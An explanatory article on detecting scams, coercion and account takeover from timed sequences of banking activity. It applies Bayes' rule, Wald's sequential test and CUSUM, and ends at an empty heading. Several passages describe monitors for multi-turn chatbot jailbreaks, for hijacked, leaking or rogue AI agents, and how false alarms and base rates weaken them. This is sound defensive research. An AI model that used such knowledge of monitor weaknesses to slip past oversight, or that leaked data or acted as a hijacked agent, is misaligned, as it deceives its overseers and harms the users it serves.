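# Detecting coercion from behavioural trajectories rather than single requests

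## Takeover, deception and coercion: who acts, and for whose purpose

Behavioural fraud detection means looking for theft, deception or pressure in the order and timing of a customer's account activity, rather than in any single request. It supplements older checks such as passwords and fingerprints, which help a bank establish who is asking, and payment limits, which restrict what that person can ask for. A customer can pass these checks and still be acting on a criminal's instructions. Companies that run AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by calling tools such as email, browsers or payment services) face a similar problem because every step of a harmful task can look harmless.

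In an invented case, a woman gets a call from a man who says he works in her bank's fraud department. He tells her that someone is emptying her account and that she must move her money to a "safe account" while he stays on the line. At 14:02 she opens the banking app on the phone she always uses and unlocks it with her fingerprint. At 14:06 she raises her daily transfer limit. At 14:09 she adds a new payee, typing in the details the caller reads out, and at 14:11 she sends £4,800 to the new account, which the caller controls.

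Each of those requests is valid. Customers routinely log in from their own phones, raise limits before buying a car, and add a payee when they hire a builder. Many banks also compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, but the check will pass if the caller has read out that name. A bank that assessed the four requests one at a time would have no reason to refuse any of them. Together, over nine minutes, they look like preparation for a payment, but they would also fit a woman putting down a deposit on a kitchen.

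The £4,800 in the example is a realistic sum. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks and payment firms, counted 6,016 cases in 2025 in which criminals posed as police or bank staff (*Annual Fraud Report 2026*). Victims lost £55.5m in 19,196 payments, or roughly £2,900 a payment and £9,200 a case, so £4,800 is well above the average payment but about half the average loss per case. These cases averaged three payments each, so the caller in the example would probably ask for more.

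### Who gave the instruction

In an account takeover, someone other than the account holder operates the account without permission. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the account holder sends the money because a criminal has deceived them. ("Push" means the payer sends the money; in a "pull" payment, such as a direct debit, the recipient collects it.) UK Finance makes the same distinction for all payment fraud, classing it as unauthorised if a third party carries out the transaction without the holder's authorisation, and as authorised if a criminal tricks the holder into making it. An authorised payment is therefore one that the customer instructed, whether or not they agreed to it in any fuller sense.

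Social engineering, which means getting people to act against their interests by deception or pressure rather than by technical attack, can lead to either kind of fraud. The same conversation would have ended in an account takeover if the caller had asked the woman to read out a one-time passcode, the short-lived code that a bank sends to confirm a login or a payment, and had then logged in himself. According to UK Finance, criminals commonly compromise cards by getting customers to reveal their passcodes, then using them to load the card into a digital wallet or to buy something online. Those losses count as unauthorised, even though the victim supplied the code.

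Scams that use remote access are harder to classify. In some impersonation scams, the caller asks to control the victim's computer, supposedly to fix a fault. If the caller fills in the payment form and the victim approves it on the victim's own phone, both are operating the account, and the label may depend on who confirmed the transfer.

UK Finance divides APP fraud by whether the victim is mistaken about who receives the money or what it is for. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay a legitimate payee but pays a criminal instead, for example after a call telling them to move money to a "safe account" or a fake email from a solicitor with new bank details for a house deposit. In "malicious payee" fraud, the victim pays the person they meant to pay, but the purpose is false because the goods never arrive, the investment fund does not exist or the fiancé is invented. A name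 check can catch some redirected payments but is little use against a false investment, because the victim already believes in the payee and, as UK Finance observes, is likely to carry on despite warnings.

### Deception, manipulation and threats

Deceiving someone means getting them to believe something false. Manipulation works through emotion, trust or haste instead of reasons, and may or may not involve a lie. APP fraud usually involves both. *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), written by the consultancy Axiom Economics for Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, names four tendencies that fraudsters exploit: being drawn to scarce bargains, trusting others, accepting good imitations as real, and deciding quickly under pressure. The safe-account call uses all of these except the bargain. The list comes from a review of the psychological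 literature, though, and Axiom Economics concedes that there is less research on which of these vulnerabilities is most common. Its stronger point is that, because victims start the payment themselves, the criminal exploits a psychological weakness rather than a technical one.

Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control what a person does. This is narrower than everyday use, in which the word can cover peer pressure, advertising or a demanding parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* acknowledges this looser use but excludes emotional manipulation and wheedling from its subject. Force acts on the body, as when a mugger presses his victim's finger against a phone's sensor. A threat puts the victim in a situation where he has to act to avoid harm. Threats are harder for a bank to deal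 with because the victim operates the account himself.

Most of the modern debate goes back to an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In this tradition, a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both are judged against a baseline, which Nozick thought could be either what normally happens or what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes one day to skip the next day's beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick classed it as a threat because the slave would prefer the morally required course of events. Critics have objected both to his two baselines and to using the victim's preference to choose between them.

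In fraud detection, "baseline" has another meaning. It is a model of normal behaviour that a bank compares with new behaviour. Nozick's difficulty still applies. If a man has controlled his wife's account for ten years, the transfers he demands are her normal behaviour, and a model built from her history will not flag the next one as unusual.

Philosophers also disagree about whether coercion has to succeed. Kiener reports that most theorists think it does, and that they also require the victim to comply in order to avoid the threatened harm. On this view, someone who thinks a robber's gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity has not acted under coercion. If they are right, coercion depends partly on the victim's reason for acting, which a bank's records don't show. A further dispute is whether the threat must be wrongful. Some philosophers think "drop the gun or I will shoot" is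 coercive even when a police officer says it while acting properly, while others count only illegitimate pressure as coercion. A bank can adopt the second definition for its own purposes, because it shouldn't block a customer who pays a real parking fine to avoid a larger one.

By this standard, the woman in the example is frightened but not coerced. The caller warns her of harm from somebody else and poses as her protector, but he doesn't threaten to harm her himself. If he had posed as a tax official and told her to pay at once or face prosecution, he would have been threatening her as well as lying to her. UK Finance lists demands for overdue tax and fictitious fines among the common impersonation scams. Discussions of "detecting coercion" often stretch the term to include people whom a criminal steers by deception alone. Below, coercion means the threat, and duress means the state of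 a person acting under one.

Real cases can be hard to classify as deception or coercion. In April 2025 a bank branch employee called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and had come back because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them to the bank and were waiting outside in a van. The customers, whom police identified as vulnerable, described the company as very pushy. They may have believed the work was worth the money or been afraid of the roofers, and the payment would have looked the same in either case.

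### Three questions about an action

It helps to ask separately who operates the account, whose purpose the action serves, and whether the operator knows whose purpose that is.

| Case | Who operates the account | Whose purpose the action serves | Does the operator know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen password | The thief | The thief's | Yes |
| Frightened victim of a "safe account" call | The account holder | The criminal's | No; she thinks she is protecting her own money |
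| Willing victim of a romance scam | The account holder | The criminal's | No; he wants the money to reach this person, and does not know that the relationship is false |
| Person forced by a partner | The account holder | The partner's | Yes |
| Carer who helps with banking | The carer | The account holder's | Yes |

The thief and the carer are both using someone else's account, so a system that measured only how far the typing or the device differed from the account holder's habits might well flag them alike. The carer may also later start paying her own bills from the account, which changes the purpose even though nobody new has logged in.

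A coercive partner may not make any threat on the day of a payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes John Stuart Mill on a law that gave a wife's earnings to her husband and compelled her to live with him. Mill thought there was some ground for regarding everything she did as done under coercion. When someone holds that kind of standing power over another person, there is no particular moment at which to look for the pressure.

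The three questions do not distinguish the coerced partner from a money mule who understands what he is doing. A money mule lets criminals pass stolen funds through his account, often for a fee. Like the partner, he is the account holder and knows he is serving another person's purpose. They differ only in why they comply. The difference matters because Cifas, a not-for-profit service through which nearly 800 British organisations share fraud data, files muling under "misuse of facility", its term for wrongdoing by the genuine account holder.

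Authentication only checks who is operating the account. It compares something the person knows, has or physically is with a record the bank made earlier. A match shows that the right credentials are present, and the bank infers that the right person is too. That inference is good but fallible, because passcodes leak through social engineering, and in a SIM swap a criminal gets the phone network to move the victim's number to his own SIM card so that he receives the bank's codes. A stronger check, such as a face scan, would prevent some of these takeovers, but it would not stop the £4,800 payment. The woman would pass the scan, as would the man sending money to an imaginary fiancée and the person being coerced by a partner standing behind the camera. Any evidence about purpose has to come from what the customer does and in what order, or from behavioural signs that someone is coaching them.

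### The units of detection

An event is one recorded action, such as the login at 14:02 or the new payee at 14:09. A session is one continuous period of use, from login to logout, or from an agent's first instruction to its last action. A trajectory is the ordered, timed record of what a user or agent did within one session or across several. Sometimes only the record across several sessions is useful. *Fraudscape 2026* (Cifas, 2026) describes criminals who disable a customer's alerts and alter the account details gradually, so that no single session need contain anything very strange.

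Whether a payment looks unusual depends on the account's normal activity. A transfer of £4,800 might be a pensioner's largest in years but routine for a building firm. UK Finance gives this as one reason false-invoice scams are hard to stop, because 68% of the losses fall on business accounts, whose owners regularly make large genuine payments.

The detection rate, or recall, and the false alarm rate together describe how well a detector performs. Suppose investigators review 10,200 sessions and establish that 200 were scams. If the system flagged 150 of those 200, its detection rate is 75%. If it also flagged 300 of the 10,000 harmless sessions, its false alarm rate is 3%. A bank can raise the detection rate as high as it likes by flagging more sessions, so the detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

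Both rates depend on someone eventually finding out which sessions were harmful. UK Finance warns that victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise what has happened. Until they do, their payments are counted as harmless, and a correct flag would count as a false alarm. A person under a partner's control may never report anything.

### How much fraud there is

APP fraud in the United Kingdom totalled £576.4m across 248,070 cases in 2025, up 19% in value and 7% in cases from 2024. Unauthorised fraud was much more frequent, at £703.4m across 3.81 million cases, but the average case was much smaller, at about £184 compared with about £2,300 for APP fraud. The table below uses UK Finance's 2025 figures, with the last two columns calculated by dividing its totals.

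| Type of APP fraud | Cases | Losses | Loss per case (approx.) | Payments per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 175,809 | £118.1m | £670 | 1.5 |
| Investment | 14,893 | £221.5m | £14,900 | 3.8 |
| Romance | 6,335 | £39.2m | £6,200 | 9.7 |
| Advance fee | 24,080 | £58.4m | £2,400 | 3.5 |
| Invoice and mandate | 2,305 | £41.3m | £17,900 | 1.6 |
| False chief executive | 197 | £5.6m | £28,000 | 1.3 |
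| Impersonation of police or bank | 6,016 | £55.5m | £9,200 | 3.2 |
| Other impersonation | 18,435 | £36.9m | £2,000 | 1.7 |

The payments column gives a rough idea of how long a sequence each type of fraud leaves to study. Most APP cases are purchase scams, which usually involve one or two modest transfers for a laptop or holiday let that does not exist. The four types that average more than three payments (investment, romance, advance fee, and impersonation of police or bank staff) account for only a fifth of cases but about 65% of the money. A bank that recognised fraud from the second or third payment would miss most victims but could still prevent a large part of the loss.

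The balance has kept shifting towards deception. *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports UK Finance figures for the first half of 2026, when APP losses rose 22% from the same period of 2025 to £316m and cases rose 25% to 138,345. Unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5m, and unauthorised cases fell 17% to 1.64 million. The gap between the two loss totals narrowed over the year from around £90m to under £28m.

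Account takeover is harder to measure because no single data series covers it. UK Finance uses the term only for card accounts, where it recorded 82,030 cases and £37.8m of losses in 2025. Takeovers of bank accounts fall mostly under remote banking fraud, in which a criminal gets into an account online, by phone or through the app and transfers money out. That category had 37,646 cases and £104.4m of losses. Together, these losses are about a quarter of those from APP fraud. Most of the remaining losses from unauthorised fraud come from purchases made with stolen card details, which do not require control of the account.

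Cifas counts takeovers across a wider range of industries. Its members recorded nearly 40,000 in the first half of 2026, 5% more than a year before, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026). Takeovers of online retail accounts rose by 84% and those of plastic cards by 59%. Probably few of these takeovers involved bank accounts, since mobile phone contracts, online retail accounts and credit cards made up around 90% of the more than 78,000 takeovers in 2025. Unauthorised SIM swaps rose by 402%, to 4,109 according to Muncaster's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (2026), equal to about a tenth of the number of takeovers.

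UK Finance counts each account or card as one case, so a person who loses money from two accounts appears twice, and the case counts leave out failed attempts. The totals also have no separate category for payments made under threat. UK Finance's definition of APP fraud requires a trick, and all eight of its types are forms of deception. A woman who sends money because her partner threatens to hurt her knows who is receiving it and gives the instruction herself, so on these definitions her payment belongs in neither the authorised nor the unauthorised total.

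## How weak signs add up over a sequence, and why rare events defeat them

Each request in the safe-account example was ordinary on its own. The case for judging such a session as a whole, rather than request by request, rests on three premises:

1. Each step is common among honest customers.
2. The combination of steps, or their order, is rare among honest customers.
3. The same combination or order is common among victims or thieves.

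If all three are true, the sequence carries information that no single step does.

The premises can fail separately, with different results. Sometimes a single step, such as a payment to an account that earlier victims have reported, is rare among honest customers. The bank can then act on that step alone and hardly needs the trajectory.

If honest customers often produce the combination too, as the customer paying a deposit on a kitchen does, the bank will get false alarms however carefully it measures. Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) ran into the same problem in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, when they tried to catch port scanners, computers that try one address after another on a network in search of a way in. Their detector flagged 33 harmless machines at one laboratory. Of these, 29 were either proxies, which pass on other people's traffic, or web crawlers,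 which really do scan the network, but to index sites for search engines.

The third premise fails when criminals don't need the combination, as in many purchase scams, where the victim may just pay a plausible seller. A bank that looks for a raised limit followed by a new payee could miss many of these victims. It may also flag sessions that are merely odd, because a combination that is rare among honest customers can be just as rare among victims. The combination is evidence of a scam only to the extent that it is more common among victims than among honest customers.

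### Bayes' rule and the active call

The likelihood ratio of a sign is the share of harmful cases that show it, divided by the share of harmless cases that show it. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update the odds of a scam:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 800 mean one scam for every 800 harmless sessions.

Under 1% of Android users combine a phone call with mobile banking, but the victim was on a call in more than one in four confirmed fraud cases, according to a 2021 article in The Paypers by Ayelet Biger-Levin of BioCatch, which sells behavioural fraud detection to banks. That makes the likelihood ratio at least 25, and Biger-Levin puts it at 30. These figures are rough because one is a share of users and the other a share of fraud cases, whereas a bank needs both as shares of sessions.

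Scams are so rare that even a sign with a likelihood ratio of 25, such as an active phone call, leaves a scam unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 20,000 is a scam. An active call raises the odds from about 1 to 20,000 to about 1 to 800, so a bank that blocked every customer on the phone would stop about 800 honest people for each victim. Two further signs with a ratio of 10 each, if independent of the call and of each other, would raise the odds to 1 to 80 and then to 1 to 8, which is about an 11% chance of a scam.

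The absence of a call is weak evidence of safety. Roughly 75% of fraud cases and 99% of honest sessions lack one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.76 and the odds of fraud fall by only about a quarter. The ratio when a call is present varies with the type of scam. In one investment scam that BioCatch (2025) described, victims were on a call for 90% of the reported fraud payments. If the figure for honest customers were still 1%, the ratio would be about 90.

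### When signs overlap

The two further signs multiplied the odds by their full factor of ten only because the example assumed they were independent, meaning that one sign is no more likely when the other is present, both among scams and among honest sessions. This is rarely true in practice.

The raised limit and the new payee might each appear in 50% of scams and 5% of honest sessions, a ratio of 10. If they were independent, both would appear in 25% of scams and 0.25% of honest sessions, a ratio of 100. But people who raise a limit usually have a particular payment in mind, often to someone new. If 40% of the honest customers and 60% of the victims who raise a limit also add a payee, both signs appear in 2% of honest sessions and 30% of scams. The combined ratio is then 15, so the new payee multiplies the odds by only 1.5 once the bank knows about the limit. After an active call, the two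 signs would bring the odds of a scam to about 1 to 53, instead of the 1 to 8 expected if they were independent.

Overlap can also help the bank. If criminals get victims to do two things together that honest customers usually do separately, the pair is stronger evidence of coercion than the product of its two ratios suggests. The second and third premises together amount to a claim that such combinations exist.

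A BioCatch (2020) data sheet describes hundreds of "digital insights", each a weak predictor, that machine learning combines into a powerful one. That is plausible as long as the model learns how the signs overlap. If a session showed a hundred independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, the odds of a scam would rise about 80-million-fold, and the bank could be practically certain of one. A system that treated a hundred overlapping signs as independent would calculate the same increase, but its conclusion would often be wrong.

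### Deciding while the sequence is still running

A bank can't wait until the session ends to add up the evidence, because the payment may be the last step. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a method for this kind of problem, the sequential probability ratio test. It works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a target detection rate and a target false alarm rate.
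2. The upper threshold is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. The lower threshold is the share of harmful cases the analyst is willing to miss, divided by the share of harmless cases that should pass.
3. A running ratio starts at 1, and each new event multiplies it by that event's likelihood ratio.
4. The test ends with an alarm if the running ratio reaches the upper threshold, and with an all-clear if it falls to the lower one. In between, the analyst waits for the next event.

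Jung and colleagues aimed for 99% detection and 1% false alarms, which gives thresholds of 99 and about 0.01. They assumed that 80% of a harmless computer's connection attempts succeed but only 20% of a scanner's do, since whoever runs a scan doesn't know which addresses are in use. Each failure therefore multiplies the running ratio by 4, and each success divides it by 4. Four failures in a row raise the ratio to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, which is above the upper threshold. If the second attempt succeeds and the rest fail, the ratio goes 4, 1, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the alarm comes at the sixth attempt. Four successes in a row bring the ratio down to 0.004, which is below the lower threshold, so the machine is classed as harmless.

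Lowering the false alarm rate makes the test slower. Cutting the target rate to 0.1% raises the upper threshold to 990, which takes five straight failures to cross. Cutting it to 0.01% raises the number of failures needed to seven. In a bank, the payment may be one of the extra events needed to reach the threshold.

The test is still faster than the alternatives. In a day of traffic at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Jung and colleagues needed about 4 connection attempts on average to flag a scanner, against 21 for the laboratory's existing rule, which counted addresses. The accuracy figures are less convincing, because the team labelled many of the scanners by their share of failed connections, the same property the detector relies on. The team concedes that this is nearly circular. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates the saving for a different task, distinguishing an AI agent that passes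 90% of its trials from one that passes only 80%. A test of fixed size needs about 109 trials, whereas Wald's test needs on average about 52 if the agent passes 90% and 34 if it passes 80%.

Wald's test assumes that a sequence is either harmful or harmless from start to finish. But a customer can bank normally for ten years and then get a call from a criminal. By then the test would have ended with an all-clear. If the bank had kept it going, years of ordinary payments would have driven the running ratio so low that a few suspicious steps could not bring it back up.

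The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, solves this by never letting the total fall below zero. It usually works with logarithms, so that the analyst adds scores instead of multiplying ratios:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + score of the latest event)

The detector raises an alarm when the total score reaches a threshold. In the invented sequence below, an event scores +2 if it is four times as common in scams as in honest use, and −1 if it is half as common.

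| Event | Score | Plain total | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the rent | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pays the electricity bill | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Sends £20 to a friend | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Pays a credit card bill | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Raises the transfer limit | +2 | −2 | 2 |
| Moves £50 into savings | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Adds a payee | +2 | −1 | 3 |
| Sends £4,800 to the new payee | +3 | +2 | 6 |

With a threshold of 5, the CUSUM raises an alarm at the £4,800 payment, when the plain total is still only 2. A threshold of 3 would raise the alarm earlier, at the new payee, before any money moved, but it would also flag the customer who is buying a kitchen.

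Unlike Wald's test, a CUSUM never stops with a finding that nothing is wrong, so on a long enough record it will raise a false alarm. Engineers therefore weigh the average number of events between false alarms against the delay in detecting a real change. As Bourazas explains in lecture slides on quality control, judging each observation alone is fine for large, abrupt shifts, but a running total detects small, persistent shifts much faster.

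Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, applied a CUSUM to conversations in which a user sends several innocuous-looking messages to coax a chatbot into producing harmful material. Their full system had a detection rate of 88.7% and a false alarm rate of 7.9%, and it raised the alarm an average of 1.11 turns before the chatbot complied. Without the CUSUM, the detection rate rose to 93.8% and the average warning to 1.49 turns, but the false alarm rate rose to 13.8%. False alarms might well be more common in real conversations, because a language model wrote the harmless conversations in the test and the researchers regenerated any that their safety classifiers flagged.

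### What totals miss and order reveals

These running totals usually give an event the same score whatever came just before it. A change of phone number, a new payee and a payment often occur in the same session. A customer who has moved abroad might pay a new landlord and then update her number, whereas a thief has a reason to change the number first, so that the bank's alerts go to him. Both sessions contain the same three events, but their order is also evidence. Suppose, again with invented percentages, that the number changes first in 80% of takeovers containing all three events and in only 10% of honest sessions containing them. That order alone then has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of takeover. If the number changes later, the ratio is about 0.22, which is evidence of innocence.

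One way to capture order is to score transitions between events instead of single events. In *Computer Intrusion Detection Based on Bayes Factors for Comparing Command Transition Probabilities*, DuMouchel (1999) estimated how likely each computer user was to type one command straight after another. He then compared how well two explanations fitted a new block of commands, either that the account's owner was typing with the usual transitions or that the commands came independently from some unknown mix. The block's score was the logarithm of the ratio between the two fits. The method caught about 78% of the 100-command blocks taken from other users to stand in for intruders, with a false alarm rate of about 6.6%.

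Estimating how often one command follows another takes much more data than counting single commands. With 300 possible commands there are 90,000 possible pairs, and most users will never have typed most of them. DuMouchel pulled the estimate for each rare pair towards the user's overall frequency for the second command, so for pairs with little data his method is close to counting single commands.

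An adversary can exploit a detector that keeps only a total. Jung and colleagues point out that a scanner that alternated between dead and live addresses would move the running ratio up and down without ever reaching either threshold. Hardly any benign machine would keep up such a regular pattern, but a test that treats each attempt as independent cannot use that regularity as evidence.

### The base-rate problem

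Considering the order, combination and accumulation of signs improves the likelihood ratio, but when harm is rare enough, even a very good ratio leaves most alarms false. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people who test positive outnumber sick people who do by about a hundred to one.

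Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching ten records, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every break-in, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it caught only 70% of break-ins, 58% of its alarms would be true. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true even with perfect detection. The false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson assumed the base rate rather than measuring it, but the conclusion would hold even if that assumption were off by a fairly large amount.

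The same arithmetic applies to a bank with a million sessions a day, where one session in 20,000 is a scam, or 50 a day. The table assumes the bank flags 40 of them. Precision is the share of alarms that are true.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Scams flagged | False alarms per scam flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 40 | 250 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 4% |
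| 0.01% | about 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 29% |

In practice the bank would flag fewer scams as it tightened the false alarm rate, so the bottom row is optimistic.

A false alarm rate also means little without its unit. At a 1% rate per session, a customer who logs in 200 times a year would have an 87% chance of at least one false alarm if alarms were independent. Real alarms tend to fall repeatedly on the same people, so fewer customers are affected. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a monitor that scores each call an AI agent makes to catch leaks of information. A 5% flag rate per call flagged 59% of episodes, compared with about 69% if the flags had been independent. With a threshold strict enough to halt no more than one harmless episode in twenty, the monitor caught only 10 of 38 leaking episodes by the first leak.

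Published tests of agent monitors often hide the problem because their samples contain so many attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven such evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They also calculated how one of their own detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions were attacks. Given one attack and one harmless session, this detector scored the attack higher 88% of the time, but at the 2% rate it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. An alert multiplied the odds of an attack by only about four. The same detector's precision, the share of its alerts that were true, ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks.

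*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports an even sharper drop in precision when failures are rare. Its failure detector had a precision of at least about 97% in test runs where 87% of the agents' attempts had failed, but the paper puts precision at 25% if 5% of attempts fail and 6% if 1% do. *StepShield* (2026) tested a language model that looks for rogue agents, at a base rate of 8.1%, which it calls realistic. The model had a detection rate of 95.4%, a false alarm rate of 5.6% and a precision of 60%. With the same detection and false alarm rates, precision would be about 15% at a base rate of 1%.

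### Staged review

Low precision is tolerable if the first alarm only triggers a second check that takes little effort. According to the encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig devised a similar approach for factory inspection in 1929, called double sampling, in which inspectors drew a second sample from a batch only if the first was inconclusive.

The worst row of the table has 10,000 false alarms and 40 true ones. If an automatic check, such as looking up how long the receiving account has been open, passed on 90% of the scams and 2% of the harmless sessions, staff would see 36 scams and 200 harmless sessions a day. That is fewer than six false alarms per scam instead of 250, because the second check multiplies the odds by another likelihood ratio, 45.

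It can do so only if it brings new information. A second model that used the same raised limit and new payee would mostly agree with the first, so the gain would shrink, as it did for overlapping signs. A later stage also cannot recover scams that an earlier one missed, such as the 14 of 50 in the example that never reach the staff.

Yan and colleagues built a second check into their chatbot monitor. When the CUSUM total is high but still below the threshold, the system simulates the conversation continuing with harmful messages and with harmless ones, and raises an alarm if the two simulations diverge enough. Removing this check cut the detection rate from 88.7% to 75.4% and raised the false alarm rate from 7.9% to 10.2%.

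Human attention is the scarcest resource in such a scheme. Drawing on studies of power station and factory operators, Axelsson thought most operators would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time, though nobody had tested this in computer security. By that standard, even the 236 cases in the example might wear the staff out. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle. A fixed share of traffic is a poor guide to that number. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier protocol in which people could review only 2% of an agent's trajectories, but for a bank with a million sessions a day, that is 20,000 reviews. Automatic responses have limits too. Jung and colleagues' detector found nearly 14,000 scanners in one day where the laboratory's own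 rule had found 122, and the laboratory's blocking system could not handle thousands of blocks a day.

The number of false alarms a bank should accept depends on the cost of each one. If the average loss per APP case is about £2,300 and there are 250 false alarms for every scam prevented, the bank breaks even at roughly £9 per false alarm. That might be enough for an automated question but probably not for a phone call from a trained investigator. Staged checks also take time. In the safe-account example, a check that began with the new payee would have had two minutes to finish unless the bank held the payment.

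## Account takeover: departure from habit and resemblance to past fraud

A bank can estimate likelihood ratios for account takeover by learning about harmless sessions from the account holder's own past and about harmful ones from earlier fraud cases. Detection systems differ in which of these sources they rely on.

A system that looks for departure from habit builds a baseline from one customer's history and flags whatever differs from it. It needs no examples of fraud, so it can catch a new method, but it may also flag a customer who buys a new phone or goes on holiday. A system that looks for resemblance to past fraud learns from sessions labelled as fraudulent or honest. It can learn not to flag customers for being on holiday, because many honest customers take holidays, but it may miss a thief whose method is new.

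The two approaches can give different results for the same session. Suppose a thief gets into a student's account at 3 a.m., adds a payee and transfers out the whole balance. If the student often sends money to new people at night, the session fits her habits but resembles past takeovers. A retired man who uses a new tablet to send his granddaughter a large wedding present departs from his habits, but his session may look nothing like past takeovers.

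### Fifty users and twenty stand-in intruders

A blind experiment with computer users gives a clear measurement of how far habit alone can go. Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, wanted to detect masqueraders, people who use somebody else's computer account. Data on real intrusions was scarce, because some intrusions go unnoticed and system operators are reluctant to admit to the rest. The team therefore used ordinary users as stand-ins for intruders:

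1. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 users of UNIX, an operating system that people control by typing commands. For privacy reasons, they kept the name of each command but not the file it acted on.
2. They picked 50 users at random as targets and used the other 20 as intruders.
3. Each target's first 5,000 commands served as training data.
4. They split the remaining commands into 100 test blocks of 100 commands each and inserted blocks from the intruders. If no intruder was present, one had a 1% chance of appearing in the next block. An intruder who was present had an 80% chance of staying for another block.
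5. Each detection method gave every test block a score and raised an alarm if the score crossed a threshold.

The people running the methods did not know how many intruders there were or where they appeared. The 40 intrusions made up 4.74% of the data, and 21 of the 50 targets had none. Half of the intrusions lasted four blocks or fewer.

| Method | What makes a block suspicious | False alarms | Intruder blocks missed |
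|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for this user and rare among other users | 1.4% | 60.6% |
| One-step Markov | Unusual transitions from one command to the next | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Sequences that fit another user better, looking back up to ten commands | 3.2% | 50.7% |
| Compression | Commands that compress poorly when added to the user's history | 5.0% | 65.8% |
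| Sequence-Match | Few matches with the user's earlier runs of ten commands | 3.7% | 63.2% |
| IPAM | Commands that the user's past transitions fail to predict | 2.7% | 58.9% |

The one-step Markov method is DuMouchel's test of command transitions. It detected 69% of the intruder blocks here, compared with 78% in his earlier report, at almost the same false alarm rate.

The methods used different thresholds, so the table does not show how they rank. When the team varied the thresholds, the best methods missed about 70% of intruder blocks at a false alarm rate of 1% and about 30% at a rate of 5%. Uniqueness did best in this range, even though it ignores the order of commands. It benefited because almost half of the commands in the training data were each used by only one person. A banking app offers every customer much the same menu, so a similar method would probably do worse there.

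The team aimed for a false alarm rate of 1% with the first four methods in the table, but none achieved it. Uniqueness and compression used thresholds that only about 1% of the training scores exceeded, yet their false alarm rates on the later data were 1.4% and 5.0%, probably because people's habits had shifted. If only one block in every 1,000 came from an intruder, even uniqueness would raise about 36 false alarms for each intruder block it caught.

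With every method set to a 1% false alarm rate, between 15% and 30% of intrusions triggered an alarm in their first block. After about ten blocks, the figure had risen to only 40% to 50%, and it was lower for compression. Combining methods might not have helped much, since the first four usually either all detected an intruder or all missed him.

Schonlau and colleagues describe their design as a worst case because the "intruders" were ordinary people doing ordinary work, whereas a real intruder might do something conspicuous, such as searching for passwords. But these people weren't trying to imitate the target, which made them easier to detect in that respect.

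The order of commands mattered for User 9. During the first eight blocks of an intrusion into this account, scores from half the methods rose while those from the other half fell. The intruder's data contained long repetitions of three commands: "sed", which edits text, "ln", which links files, and "sh", which runs a script. User 9 had used all three before, but had never gone from "sed" to "ln" or from "ln" to "sh". The uniqueness method therefore found no new commands, and the repetitions were easy to compress, but every method that tracked transitions gave a high score. This explanation is the team's hypothesis. In a bank, the equivalent would be a customer who has changed her phone number, added payees and emptied her savings on separate occasions, but never one straight after another.

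### When an intruder becomes part of the baseline

A baseline needs regular updates because habits change. But an update can also add an undetected intruder's commands to the owner's history, which makes the intruder look more familiar the next time. This is called contamination of the baseline.

The uniqueness method is especially vulnerable. An intruder who mostly uses common commands can score slightly below zero, well under the alarm threshold of 0.23, while also using a few rare commands. After the update, those rare commands would count as the owner's. The team set a second, stricter threshold of −0.05 and added data to the baseline only if it scored below that. For the one-step Markov method, they added a block only if the blocks on either side of it were also free of alarms. This keeps the first or last block of an intrusion out of the baseline when the method misses that block but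 catches the middle.

If a system leaves everything that looks odd out of its updates, the baseline becomes narrower than the person's real behaviour. The alarm threshold, which the system calculates from the baseline, also falls, and eventually normal variation sets off alarms. This happened to the compression method. Both it and Sequence-Match worked better without updates. Uniqueness and the hybrid Markov method improved with updates despite the risk of contamination.

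### Hijacked office accounts

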